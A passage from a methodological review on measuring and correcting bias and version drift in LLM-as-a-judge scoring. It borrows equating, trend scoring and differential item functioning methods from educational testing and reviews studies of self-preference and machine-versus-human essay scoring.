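LLM judges show no general trend towards harsher or more lenient scoring, and even successive versions of Claude Sonnet moved in opposite directions. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a year, its pupils' writing would appear to decline by 0.74 standard deviations. Linking each version to the human scores with 100 anchor essays removes this false decline on average, and the remaining error is no more than 13 points in 95 per cent of cases.

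A paired t-test on the scores that both versions of the judge give the same 20 essays can show when a new link is needed. In Sunkavalli's simulations, this test caught each of the four larger shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. It is too weak to reliably detect the 19-point shift between versions of Opus. The differences between versions had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the standard error with 20 essays is between 10 and 23 points. About 100 essays were enough to detect the Opus shift.

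Sunkavalli had expected updates to change a judge's severity but not its agreement with human scores. That prediction also failed, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Tracking agreement is still a less efficient way to detect an update, and it does not show which way the scores moved or by how much.

Changing the rubric can affect a judge's severity as much as changing the model. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate scores, the judges' severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations.

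Sometimes a new link cannot repair the damage. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and each pair differed in its own way:

- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6** became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. A new link can largely correct the average.
- **Gemma 3 to 4** became harsher on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. A constant offset cannot follow this. Stretching the scale could in principle, but a straight line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in how far the two versions differed on individual proposals. The new version had mostly reordered them.
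- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2** gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score. Its written comments remained specific to each proposal, but no conversion can recover differences that are missing from the scores.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new version of the judge with about 200 calls on anchor texts before adopting it. They advise against using the new version if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones. If the two versions rank the texts less consistently with each other than either does across repeated runs, they recommend rescoring everything or keeping the old version. Computing a new link is enough only if neither problem appears. They settled the thresholds after seeing some of the data, so the procedure needs more testing. In an early test, replacing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 required a new link under this procedure.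 The two versions placed 33 per cent of proposals on opposite sides of a cut-off, and the new link reduced this to 19 per cent.

### Trend scoring

Testing organisations had this problem with human markers long before LLM judges existed. Suppose candidates answer the same essay question in May and October, and the October marks are lower. Either the October candidates are weaker or the October markers are harsher. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes trend scoring, in which the October markers would also score a sample of the May papers. Those papers are the same as before, so any shift in their scores comes from the marking.

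Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied this on a licensing exam for teachers, in which written answers count for about 30 per cent of the roughly 114 total points. When the testers reused two forms of the exam, they mixed the answers of more than 500 earlier candidates in with the new ones for the new markers to rescore. The rescoring lowered the earlier candidates' average total by 0.84 points on one form and raised it by 0.72 on the other. Without it, the converted scores would have had typical errors of 0.91 and 0.75 points, and the exam's administrators consider anything above half a point large. Rescoring with one marker instead of two gave nearly the same conversion at less cost.

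Rescoring old papers can also equate tests about as accurately as assigning candidates to tests at random, as Kim, Walker and McHale (2008) found in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*.

The choice of which exam papers to rescore can bias the comparison. If only papers that got top marks the first time are rescored, their new scores will be lower on average even if the markers are exactly as severe as before, because some of the original marks were lucky. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that an ordinary paired t-test can show a change in either direction merely because of how the testers selected the papers. Their solution uses papers that two people marked on the first occasion. Among papers that the first person gave a 4, for instance, they compare the second person's scores with the new markers'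 scores, and then combine the results across all the starting scores. They note that the same problem arises when a revised scoring engine replaces an old one. For an LLM judge, a simple precaution is to pick the anchor texts at random instead of by the old version's scores.

Trend scoring is easily applied to judges that monitor a product continuously. If a chatbot's average score falls, either its answers or the judge may have changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixes a fixed set of human-scored answers into the stream and has the current judge rescore them. A change in the chatbot cannot affect these old answers, so a shift in their scores indicates that the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs.

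Li also found that the common practice of repeating a conventional significance test every time a new score arrives gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams where the judge had not changed, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong. Li uses a test that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm fixed however often one checks. Someone who runs the 20-essay monitor every week would need a similar correction.

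Anchors reveal changes in a judge's scoring only on the kinds of text they contain. A new version of a judge could give machine-written essays higher scores while scoring student essays as before, and anchors made up only of student essays would not detect the change.

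## Whether one link holds for both human and machine text

One link can serve both human and machine text only if fitting it to either kind alone would give the same link. This requirement is population invariance, applied to the sources of the texts. Testing it is the most direct check equating offers of whether a score means the same thing for both sources. We fit one link to the human-written texts and another to the machine-written texts, then compare the two. This takes no more data than an ordinary single-group link, provided that both evaluators scored texts from both sources and we know the source of each text.

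### Measuring how far the links disagree

Take a judge's score of 4.5 in the running example. Both sources get scores around there fairly often, so neither link has to stretch beyond its data. The linear links give these panel equivalents:

- Human-written texts: 3.9 + 1.25 × (4.5 − 3.6) = 5.03
- Machine-written texts: 4.2 + 1.4 × (4.5 − 4.8) = 3.78
- All 400 texts pooled: 4.05 + 0.98 × (4.5 − 4.2) = 4.34

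So a 4.5 from the judge is worth 1.25 points more on the panel's scale if a person wrote the text.

Dorans and Holland proposed summarising such disagreements with a root-mean-square difference:

RMSD(x) = √( Σ w_j [e_j(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ_P

Here e_j(x) is the link for source j, e(x) is the pooled link, w_j is the weight of source j, and σ_P is the standard deviation of the panel's scores over all the texts, which is 0.876 in the example. At x = 4.5, the human link is 0.682 above the pooled link and the machine link is 0.563 below it. With equal weights, the root-mean-square difference is 0.63 points, or 0.71 panel standard deviations.

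A second version of the measure averages the squared differences over all the judge's scores before taking the square root. In the example it comes to 0.82 standard deviations, but scores such as 3, which almost no machine-written text receives, inflate it. It falls to 0.55 if we count each link only over the scores its own source receives.

Weighting each source by its share of the texts can hide a link's failure for the smaller group. Suppose 90 per cent of the texts were machine-written. The pooled link would then nearly coincide with the machine link, and at 4.5 it would undervalue human-written texts by 1.06 points. Weighting by share would still give an overall difference of only 0.38 points, whereas equal weights would give 0.76. Some researchers published in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (edited by von Davier and Liu, 2006) have argued for equal weights. These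 seem right for human and machine text, given methodologists' usual purpose of protecting the smaller group.

Dorans and Holland showed that when the links are parallel lines, the measure depends only on the gap between the groups' averages on each test, in standard deviations. For two equally weighted sources, it is half the difference between the two tests' gaps. In the example, the gap between machine and human text is 1.34 standard deviations of the judge's scores and 0.34 of the panel's, so the result is 0.50. The example's links are only roughly parallel, but this calculation is a useful check when a publication reports averages and no individual scores.

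They also derived an upper limit from the correlation between the two tests. If the weights match each source's share of the texts, the parallel-line measure cannot exceed

√(2(1 − r)).

The judge and the panel correlate at about .55 over all 400 texts, which allows a difference of up to 0.95 standard deviations. Only a correlation above .84 would rule out a difference of half a point on this scale. Few of the correlations that people cite in favour of LLM judges are that high.

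### A difference that matters

Even good exam forms produce slightly different links in different groups, so testers compare the gap between links with a "difference that matters", conventionally half a unit on the reporting scale, because smaller gaps mostly disappear when scores are rounded. If the panel reports whole points, the threshold is 0.5 and the example fails at 4.5, where a human-written text would get a 5 from its own link and a 4 from the pooled one.

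Half a point is a sensible threshold for one person's score, but it is much too lax for comparing the average scores of human and machine texts. The panel puts machine-written texts only 0.3 points ahead on average, so an error of 0.4 points in favour of human texts could reverse that result and still fall within the threshold. The threshold for comparing averages should be well below the smallest gap that anyone wants to interpret.

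Chance also makes the links differ a little, and because the measure cannot be negative, it is always above zero in a sample. With 200 texts per source, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.05 points at a score of 4.5, so it does not explain the 0.63. With 20 texts per source, it would produce about 0.16. These figures hold only if the texts are independent. If the machine-written texts come from a few models, resampling whole models is a safer way to estimate the error.

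### What can pull the links apart

A large root-mean-square difference shows that one link is not enough for both human and machine text, but it doesn't show why. Either evaluator may be biased, or the two may value different qualities, such as polish and depth of argument, that go together in text from one source but not the other.

Unequal reliability can also make the link differ between human and machine text, even when neither set of raters favours either kind. For example, a judge and a panel might agree perfectly about the true quality of every text, but with random error that has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the judge's scores and 0.6 in the panel's. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 among human-written texts but only 0.4 among machine-written ones. Error then makes up a larger share of the variance in scores for machine text, and the panel's reliability is .31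 there, compared with .64 for human text. The slope of the link from judge to panel scores is 1.21 for human text and 1.61 for machine text. If true quality averages 3.9 for human text and 4.2 for machine text, a judge's score of 3 converts to a panel score of 2.8 for a human-written text and 2.3 for a machine-written one.

Random error cannot be the main explanation in the running example. It changes a link's slope but does not move an evaluator's average for a source, and the judge's average is 0.3 below the panel's on human text and 0.6 above it on machine text. The judge is also not just using a wider scale, since its scores vary less than the panel's within each source.

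Passing the invariance test is weaker evidence that a link is sound than failing it is that the link is unsound. *Anchor Test Type and Population Invariance* describes a case in which an anchor with the wrong content gave equatings that were strongly invariant but unsound. Something similar could easily happen with text. If the judge and the panel both give fluent machine prose an undeserved extra half point, the two links will agree, but a 4 will still represent lower quality in that prose than in human text.

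### The GRE essays

ETS, which runs the GRE, an American exam for applicants to graduate school, has compared its human raters with its scoring engine, e-rater, on machine-written essays. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models answer two GRE questions 100 times each, producing 2,000 essays. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that machines had written any of them, and e-rater scored them too. The models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how well models write.

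| Model | Raters' mean | e-rater's mean | Difference | Raters' equivalent of an e-rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 | 4.1 |
| Llama (original) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 | 2.7 |

The last column comes from applying the equipercentile method to each model's published score distribution. e-rater scored all ten models higher than the human raters did, and the differences for the six models not shown were between 0.48 and 0.69.

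These figures show why machine-written essays should not be treated as coming from a single source. Subtracting the median difference of about 0.67 from every e-rater score would leave the original Llama's scores 1.55 points too high and Gemini's 0.37 too low. The original Llama is an extreme case. The raters gave 78 per cent of its essays a 2 or less and none more than a 4, while e-rater gave more than a third of them a 5 or 6.

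Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that e-rater relies on features such as grammar, usage and mechanics, which are good enough for scoring human essays but not for machine essays with almost faultless language and shallow content. Hao (2026) explains in *AI-assisted Writing* that people who write clean, well-organised prose also tend to reason better, so an engine can treat such prose as a sign of good reasoning, but a language model can produce the prose without the reasoning.

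The feature scores fit this account. Even the original Llama made fewer errors of usage and mechanics than a sample of human test-takers. It also had the highest score of all on "development", which e-rater computes from the average length of an essay's sections, so long-winded text can do well on it. But nobody has shown that reweighting the features would close the gap. A revised version of the study, *AI-generated Essays* (2025), recommends reweighting them and adding features that capture deeper thinking.

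Part of the gap could also come from the raters. They did not know that machines had written the essays, but they read many answers to the same two questions, and most models' answers resembled one another more than human answers do. A rater who sees the same argument repeatedly may start marking it down.

Differences between e-rater and human scores on an earlier version of the GRE suggest how a weak essay can get a high machine score. The average scores from e-rater and human raters differed noticeably for some demographic groups. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, concluded that raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A rater following such a rule might give a 2 to any essay that never takes a position, but in a weighted sum good grammar can make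 up for the missing position. The Hechinger Report describes a similar pattern on ETS's English test for foreign students, where e-rater tended to give higher scores than people did to candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. One suggested reason is that some candidates had memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human raters could see were off-topic.

A more serious weakness of the study as a test of invariance is that it estimates the gap between e-rater and human raters only for machine essays. Zhong and colleagues had 200 human-written GRE essays from 2021, but they used them to compare language features and to train detectors of machine text. They cite research from 2016 for e-rater's agreement with raters on human essays. If e-rater had also scored human essays on these two questions 0.65 points above the raters, GPT-4o's result would indicate general leniency rather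 than a difference between sources.

That is unlikely, because ETS calibrates e-rater to human scores. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) found that e-rater's average scores were almost identical to human raters' for most groups of GRE candidates, although it scored essays from mainland China much higher than the raters did. Still, having the same raters score the 200 human essays would have settled the question with little extra work.

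Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, trained several kinds of scoring engine on human essays, then used them to score 15,437 human essays and 3,023 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Engines built on pretrained language models such as BERT scored the GPT essays 10 to 15 per cent higher than the human ones on average. Engines based on hand-chosen features, and older neural networks, scored the human essays considerably higher. Because the two groups of engines rank the sources in opposite order, no single increasing linear link between their scores can fit both sources' averages. The GPT essays had no human scores, so we can't tell from this study which engines were closer to the truth. The engines built on language models were more accurate on human essays, but they may not be more accurate on machine text.

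There is little evidence on newer models. When Hao returned to the subject in June 2026, he still reported the findings of the GRE study. The gap may well be smaller for current models, partly because e-rater's scores for GPT-4o already averaged 5.32 out of 6, which leaves them much less room to rise than human raters' scores. A smaller gap would not by itself mean that e-rater had become better at scoring machine text.

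### Subgroup limits for automated scoring

Testing organisations have a simpler check that needs no links. They subtract the average human score from the average automated score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), whose guidelines became standard, flags an engine if this standardised difference exceeds 0.15 overall or 0.10 for any subgroup. The subgroups are normally groups of test-takers, but texts can also be grouped by whether a human or a machine wrote them. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) notes that testers also commonly require a correlation of at least .70 with human scores. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2024) argues that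 the 2012 guidelines apply equally to scoring by language models.

The running example shows why an overall limit is not enough. The judge's overall difference is 0.17, barely over the limit, and the pooled link reduces it to zero. Compared with the panel's scores, however, the converted scores are still 0.44 standard deviations too low for human-written texts and 0.62 too high for machine-written ones. The pooled link also leaves machine text 1.17 points ahead, compared with 1.2 before linking and 0.3 in the panel's scores.

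On the GRE essays, e-rater's standardised difference was far outside the subgroup limit for every model. It was about 1.1 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Gemini, which had the smallest difference of the ten models. Each model's essays are fairly uniform, so their scores have a small standard deviation, which makes the standardised difference larger. But even if the divisor were a full point, which is more than the standard deviation of any model's scores, Gemini's difference would be 0.30.

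Most evaluations have too few texts to show that a judge meets the limit. For the 200 human-written texts in the example, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.11 standard deviations, which is larger than the limit. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,000 human-written texts.

The rule can also flag a judge that treats both sources alike. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of psychology essays in which machine marks were more lenient than instructors' on weak work and harsher on strong work. A judge like that would appear biased against whichever source produced the better texts, even if it ignored the source. To rule this out, we have to compare texts of equal quality.

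### Using a separate link for each source

If one link does not hold for both human and machine text, one remedy is to fit a separate link for each source. The judge would then fall within the subgroup limits, because each link by construction gives its source the same average score as the panel. But the difference between the two averages would also come from the panel, as it does in a regression that includes the source, so the judge would add no independent evidence about which source's text is better.

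Separate links are still useful for scoring more texts from known sources cheaply, if we accept the panel's view of each source. They are much riskier when the source is uncertain. A student whose essay gets a 4.5 from the judge would lose 1.25 points if someone wrongly classed it as machine-written. Zhong and colleagues found that detectors classified between 91 and almost 100 per cent of GRE essays correctly when trained on essays from the model they had to detect, but they expect accuracy to fall when people revise a model's draft. Neither link is clearly right for a text that a person and a model wrote together.

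## Differential item functioning: separating bias from a real difference in quality

When two groups of candidates get different results on an exam question, testers have to compare similar candidates. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains that ETS matches candidates from the two groups on the knowledge and skill that the exam measures, then compares how the matched candidates did on the question. Any difference that remains is differential item functioning (DIF), and the difference that matching removes is impact.

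For text, the judge's score replaces the exam question, and the matching variable can be any other measure of quality, such as the panel's score.

In the running example, the judge scored machine-written texts 1.2 points higher than human-written ones, and the panel scored them 0.3 higher. Within each source, the judge's score rises by about 0.46 for every extra point from the panel, so the panel's 0.3-point gap predicts a gap of only 0.14 in the judge's scores. That 0.14 is impact. The other 1.06 points are DIF: on average, the judge scores a machine-written text 1.06 points above a human-written text to which the panel gave the same score. (Subtracting one gap from the other gives 0.9, but this assumes that a point is worth the same on both scales.)

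A fair item can show DIF. Zieky's example is a question about breast cancer on a licensing exam for nurses. Women may do better on it than men with the same total score, but the question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer. It might be unfair on a test of general knowledge. Matching can also miss part of what the exam measures. If a mathematics test is mostly algebra, two candidates with equal totals are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, and a fair geometry question may show DIF. Similarly, if a judge checks facts and the panel hardly does, the judge will have good reason to score accurate texts higher than the panel's scores predict.

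The choice of matching variable also determines which evaluator appears biased. The calculation is equally correct if we match on the judge's score instead, but the panel then appears biased against machine-written texts. Among texts the judge scored 4.2, the panel scores the machine-written ones about 0.65 points lower than the human-written ones.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform if it is the same at every level of quality, as when a judge adds half a point to all machine-written texts. It is non-uniform if it varies with quality. For example, a judge that overvalues fluent prose might overrate weak machine-written essays by a full point but score strong ones correctly. DIF can also change direction along the scale, and its average may then be close to zero even though the judge scores almost every text wrongly.

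Subtracting a constant from one source's scores removes uniform DIF, but non-uniform DIF needs a correction that depends on quality as well as source.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The most widely used DIF statistic applies to questions with two possible outcomes, such as right and wrong. For text, the outcome could be whether a judge marks a rubric criterion as met. Suppose our judge decides whether each of the 400 texts is well organised, and we sort the texts into three bands by the panel's overall score. The figures are again invented.

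| Panel's score | Human-written: judged well organised | Machine-written: judged well organised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 26 of 65 (40%) | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| 4 | 49 of 82 (60%) | 83 of 110 (75%) |
| 5 or higher | 40 of 53 (75%) | 54 of 62 (87%) |

In each band, call the number of human-written texts that meet the criterion A and the number that fail it B. Call the corresponding numbers of machine-written texts C and D, and the total N. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands:

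α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N) = 12.75 / 27.50 = 0.46.

An α of 1 would mean that the judge treats matched texts alike. Here a human-written text has 0.46 times the odds of a matched machine-written text, a ratio of 2.2 in favor of the machine-written text. Without matching, the ratio would be 2.5, so the difference in the panel's scores explains only a little of the judge's preference.

ETS converts the ratio to its own scale of question difficulty by taking −2.35 × ln(α), which gives +1.81 in this case. A positive value favours the group under study, here the machine-written texts. ETS then sorts questions into three classes:

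- **A:** the value is below 1.0 in size or does not differ significantly from zero.
- **B:** everything between A and C.
- **C:** the value is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.0.

A value of 1.0 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, and a value of 1.5 to a ratio of about 1.9. Our criterion's value is large enough for class C but falls just short of being significantly greater than 1.0. With a standard error of 0.54, it would need to be about 1.89. The criterion therefore goes into class B.

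Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often fails to detect DIF even in large samples. Part of the reason is that the estimate has to reach 1.5, so a question whose true value is exactly 1.5 will miss class C about half the time, however many people take the test.

How closely people examine a question depends on its class. ETS's test developers choose class A questions where they can. They may use a class C question only if the exam needs it, and they must record why and get a reviewer to agree. For the NAEP survey, a committee of test developers and subject specialists reviews questions with strong DIF and decides whether bias is the cause, according to NAEP's *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*. Similarly, people could review a judge by reading some matched pairs of texts and working out what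 the judge is responding to.

Wide bands can produce false DIF. In the example, the panel gave a 2 to 18 human-written texts in the lowest band but to none of the machine-written ones, so the machine-written texts in that band are better on average. Matching on every score point is safer if there are enough texts.

### Ordinal logistic regression

Most judges give graded scores, which a researcher would have to cut into two categories to use the basic Mantel-Haenszel method. Ordinal logistic regression uses the full scale and can also detect non-uniform DIF. Let M be the panel's score, and let G be 1 for machine-written texts and 0 for human-written ones. Three models predict the log-odds that the judge gives a score of k or higher:

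1. a_k + b₁M
2. a_k + b₁M + b₂G
3. a_k + b₁M + b₂G + b₃(M × G)

In the first model, only quality affects the judgement. The second allows the judge to favour one source by the same amount at every level of quality, so if it fits significantly better than the first, there is uniform DIF. The third allows the size of the preference to change with quality, and a significantly better fit than the second indicates non-uniform DIF. To test each step, we double the gain in log-likelihood and compare the result with 3.84, the 5 per cent threshold for one extra coefficient.

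With thousands of texts, even a trivial preference will pass this test, so researchers also check how much the extra terms improve the model's predictions. *Psychometric Analysis and Cross‐Cultural Comparisons*, which compares the Italian and English versions of a questionnaire on sense of humour, treats a gain in pseudo-R² below 0.035 as negligible and a gain of 0.070 or more as large. Pseudo-R² is a rough counterpart of the share of variance explained. The method also assumes that each coefficient is the same at every cut-off. A judge that favours machine-written texts when choosing between a 5 and a 6, but not between a 2 and a 3, would violate this assumption.

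### The standardised mean difference

Odds ratios are hard to relate to a 1-to-6 scale. The standardised mean difference is simpler, because it is in the judge's own points:

SMD = Σ w_m × (judge's mean for machine text at m − judge's mean for human text at m).

Here m is a panel score, and w_m is the share of machine-written texts with that score. Weighting by w_m gives the average advantage for the machine-written texts that people submitted, rather than for texts spread evenly across the panel scores.

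In the running example, the judge's means at the commonest panel scores would be roughly these:

| Panel's score | Machine-written texts | Judge's mean, human text | Judge's mean, machine text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 3.17 | 4.29 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 110 | 3.65 | 4.71 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 56 | 4.13 | 5.14 | 1.01 |

With the six remaining texts included, the weighted average is 1.06. The differences shrink slightly as quality rises, so the DIF is a little non-uniform, but not enough to matter.

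NAEP's *The Standardization Method* describes how the survey uses this statistic for writing tests. NAEP divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores and flags any ratio of 0.25 or more. Our judge's ratio is 1.18. Some of these writing tests contain only two tasks, which makes a student's total score an unreliable matching variable, so NAEP reports the differences without testing their significance.

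### Purifying the matching variable

Researchers without a panel may match texts on the judge's own total score across several criteria. This is circular, because any bias in the judge also affects the total. ETS partly corrects the same problem in exams through purification, which means running a preliminary DIF analysis, removing the flagged questions from the total, and matching candidates again on the rest. Some researchers repeat this until the list of flagged questions stops changing.

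In *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) simulated 40 conditions and found that purification helped when the biased questions all favoured one group. When biases in opposite directions cancelled out, the original total was already fair, and purification made the results slightly worse. They recommend purifying if the pattern of DIF is unknown, since the possible loss is small.

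DIF analysis cannot remove a bias that affects every criterion equally. Suppose a judge scores five criteria and adds half a point on each to any machine-written text. A machine-written text and a human-written text with the same total will then have the same score on each criterion, on average. The analysis will find no DIF, although the machine-written text is half a point worse on each.

Matching on the total also distorts unequal biases. Suppose the judge adds a full point to machine texts for style and half a point for each of the other four criteria, for an average bias of 0.6. In texts matched on the total, style appears to favour machines by only 0.4, and each of the other criteria appears to favour humans by 0.1. Purification would remove style from the total, and the other four criteria would then look fair even though each still favoured machines by half a point.

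A judge's bias is likely to include a general liking for one source's prose, which halo effects would spread across the criteria. Zieky's answer to the circularity in exams is to collect other evidence that the total score is valid. For text, at least part of the matching variable therefore has to come from outside the judge.

### How an unreliable matching variable creates false DIF

Random error in an outside measure, such as a panel's score, can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose machine-written texts are better on average. When the panel gives a machine-written text and a human-written text the same score, it is more likely to have overrated the human-written one, because that text comes from the weaker group. The machine-written text is therefore probably better, and a fair judge will tend to score it higher and so appear to favor machine-written texts.

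The size of this effect is easy to derive. Let T be a text's true quality and M = T + error the panel's score. Let ρ be the panel's reliability within each source and μ the average true quality for the source. The best estimate of true quality lies between the panel's score and the source's average:

E[T | M] = ρM + (1 − ρ)μ.

If an unbiased judge's score rises by β for each point of true quality, its expected scores for machine and human texts with the same M differ by

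β × (1 − ρ) × (μ_machine − μ_human).

The false DIF is the product of the slope, one minus the reliability, and the true difference in quality. With a slope of 1, a reliability of 0.6 and a true difference of 0.5, it is 0.2 points. If the two sources average 4.25 and 3.75 and a text from each scores 4, the best estimates of the texts' true quality are 4.1 and 3.9.

The error always favours the source that is better on average. Collecting more texts makes the error look more certain without reducing it.

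Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997), in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, compared DIF methods in simulations. All the methods performed about equally well when the two groups had the same ability. When the groups' average abilities differed by one standard deviation, the Mantel and standardised mean difference methods produced many more false alarms than SIBTEST. The difference was greatest for short tests and for questions that sharply separated good and poor candidates.

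SIBTEST, which Robin Shealy and William Stout published in 1993, corrects for unreliability. It estimates each group's average true score at each matching score, much as in the formula above, and then compares the groups at equal estimated true scores.

A second independent rating of each text makes a similar correction possible with ordinary regression. Call the two panel ratings M₁ and M₂. Within each source, we can estimate the slope on true quality as

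β = cov(judge, M₁) / cov(M₂, M₁).

Random error in M₁ affects neither covariance if it is unrelated to the errors in M₂ and in the judge's score. The DIF is then the gap between the sources in the judge's scores, minus β times the gap in the panel's scores. In the running example, the panel's reliability is .64, so the correction raises the slope from 0.46 to 0.72 and lowers the DIF from 1.06 to 0.98. The DIF changes little because the panel sees little difference in quality between the sources.

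Both remedies deal only with random error. If the raters and the judge both favor long answers, two ratings will agree because of length rather than quality.

### Testing whether judges favour their own outputs

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) applies the logic of DIF to test whether an LLM judge overrates its own text. Earlier researchers had often compared a judge's average score for its own text with its average for other models' text, but a judge that writes better than the other models would then appear biased. Others had compared the judge's scores for its own text with human scores, but a judge that is lenient toward all text would then appear to favor its own.

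Their regression predicts the score that judge j gives to a text:

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j × reference score + γ_j × own + λ × family + η + error.

The reference score is the average of three human ratings. The term δ_j is the judge's general leniency, and β_j is how steeply its scores rise with the reference score. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, such as another version of Claude. The η term allows for differences between the rubric's criteria. So γ_j measures self-bias and is the same kind of quantity as b₂, which measures uniform DIF.

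For example, one simulated judge has a slope of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25. If two texts both have a reference score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own text 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The raw averages can hide this bias. When the judge's own texts are worse than the others, the bias offsets part of the difference in quality and the judge looks fair. When its own texts are better, the gap between the averages is larger than the bias.

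For the real test, nine models answered 596 prompts, producing 5,364 completions. The prompts asked for summaries or answers to open-ended questions. Trained human raters and the nine models scored the completions with the same rubric, which had six criteria, including helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the input.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own text, especially on faithfulness. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases and the differences between the models were both small. Most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02, which was roughly the size of the self-bias.

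The human ratings were noisy, which makes some of these results doubtful. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged only .28, where 1 is perfect. All three raters gave the same score 81 per cent of the time, but mostly because high scores were common. If we treat .28 as the reliability of one rating, the average of three has a reliability of about .54. Almost half of any true difference in quality, multiplied by the slope, would then appear as bias. Strong models would seem to overrate their own outputs, and weak models to underrate theirs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the stronger models here, and Llama 3 8B is one of the two weakest.

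Noise is unlikely to explain everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated the weaker models in its family, whereas noise would have pushed the estimate for them down. Llama 3 8B scored itself most harshly on faithfulness, where the human raters saw hardly any difference between models, so there was little for noise to distort. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also got similar results when they controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with average scores from a separate family of models. Still, correcting for unreliability would have been a more direct check.

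All 5,364 completions came from models, so the study does not show how the judges treat human writing. The same regression could test this if "machine-written" replaced "own". The published version can detect only uniform bias, so it would also need an interaction with the reference score to detect bias that varies with that score.

### Comparing judges on the same texts

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) removed differences in quality without a matching variable. They took models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and had a judge from each family compare responses from every pair of families in both orders. With 194 prompts, this produced 9,312 judgments.

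Across the four families, how much more often a judge preferred its own family's responses to those of other families mostly reflected which family wrote the best responses. This difference correlated at .95 with the families' overall strength. Used as a measure of bias, it made Qwen's judge look very biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi's look neutral.

Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same responses. Counting a tie as half a win, Qwen's responses won 62.0 per cent of the time with Qwen's judge and 54.4 per cent with the others. Yi's won 49.7 per cent with Yi's judge and 42.1 per cent with the others, so Yi's judge, which had looked neutral, favoured its own family about as much as Qwen's did. The advantage from having a judge of the same family was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and it averaged 6.7 points over all four families.

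These numbers are probably too low, because Awuni and colleagues counted a case as a tie whenever the judge changed its verdict after the two responses swapped places. This happened in 55 per cent of cases, and counting them as ties removes any preference for a model family along with the preference for a position. They also had people compare some of the responses without knowing who wrote them, and the effect was about as large after accounting for the human verdicts.

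Judges may prefer text from their own family because it is familiar. They found such text much easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent. This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, since a judge may also find good writing easier to predict.

Comparing evaluators on the same texts avoids both impact and noisy matching, but it shows only how the evaluators differ from one another. If all four judges overrated Qwen's responses equally, the comparison would not detect it. This is a serious limitation when comparing human and machine text, because LLM judges may well share a preference for machine prose. Adding a human panel would expose a shared preference, as in the running example, but would not show whether the panel or the judges were right.

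### A hard case from peer review

Scientists now use language models both to write papers and to review them. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined whether reviews written with a model's help favour papers written with one, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and called a text LLM-aided if the estimate exceeded 15 per cent. An LLM-aided paper may therefore be mostly human-written, and some texts will be in the wrong category.

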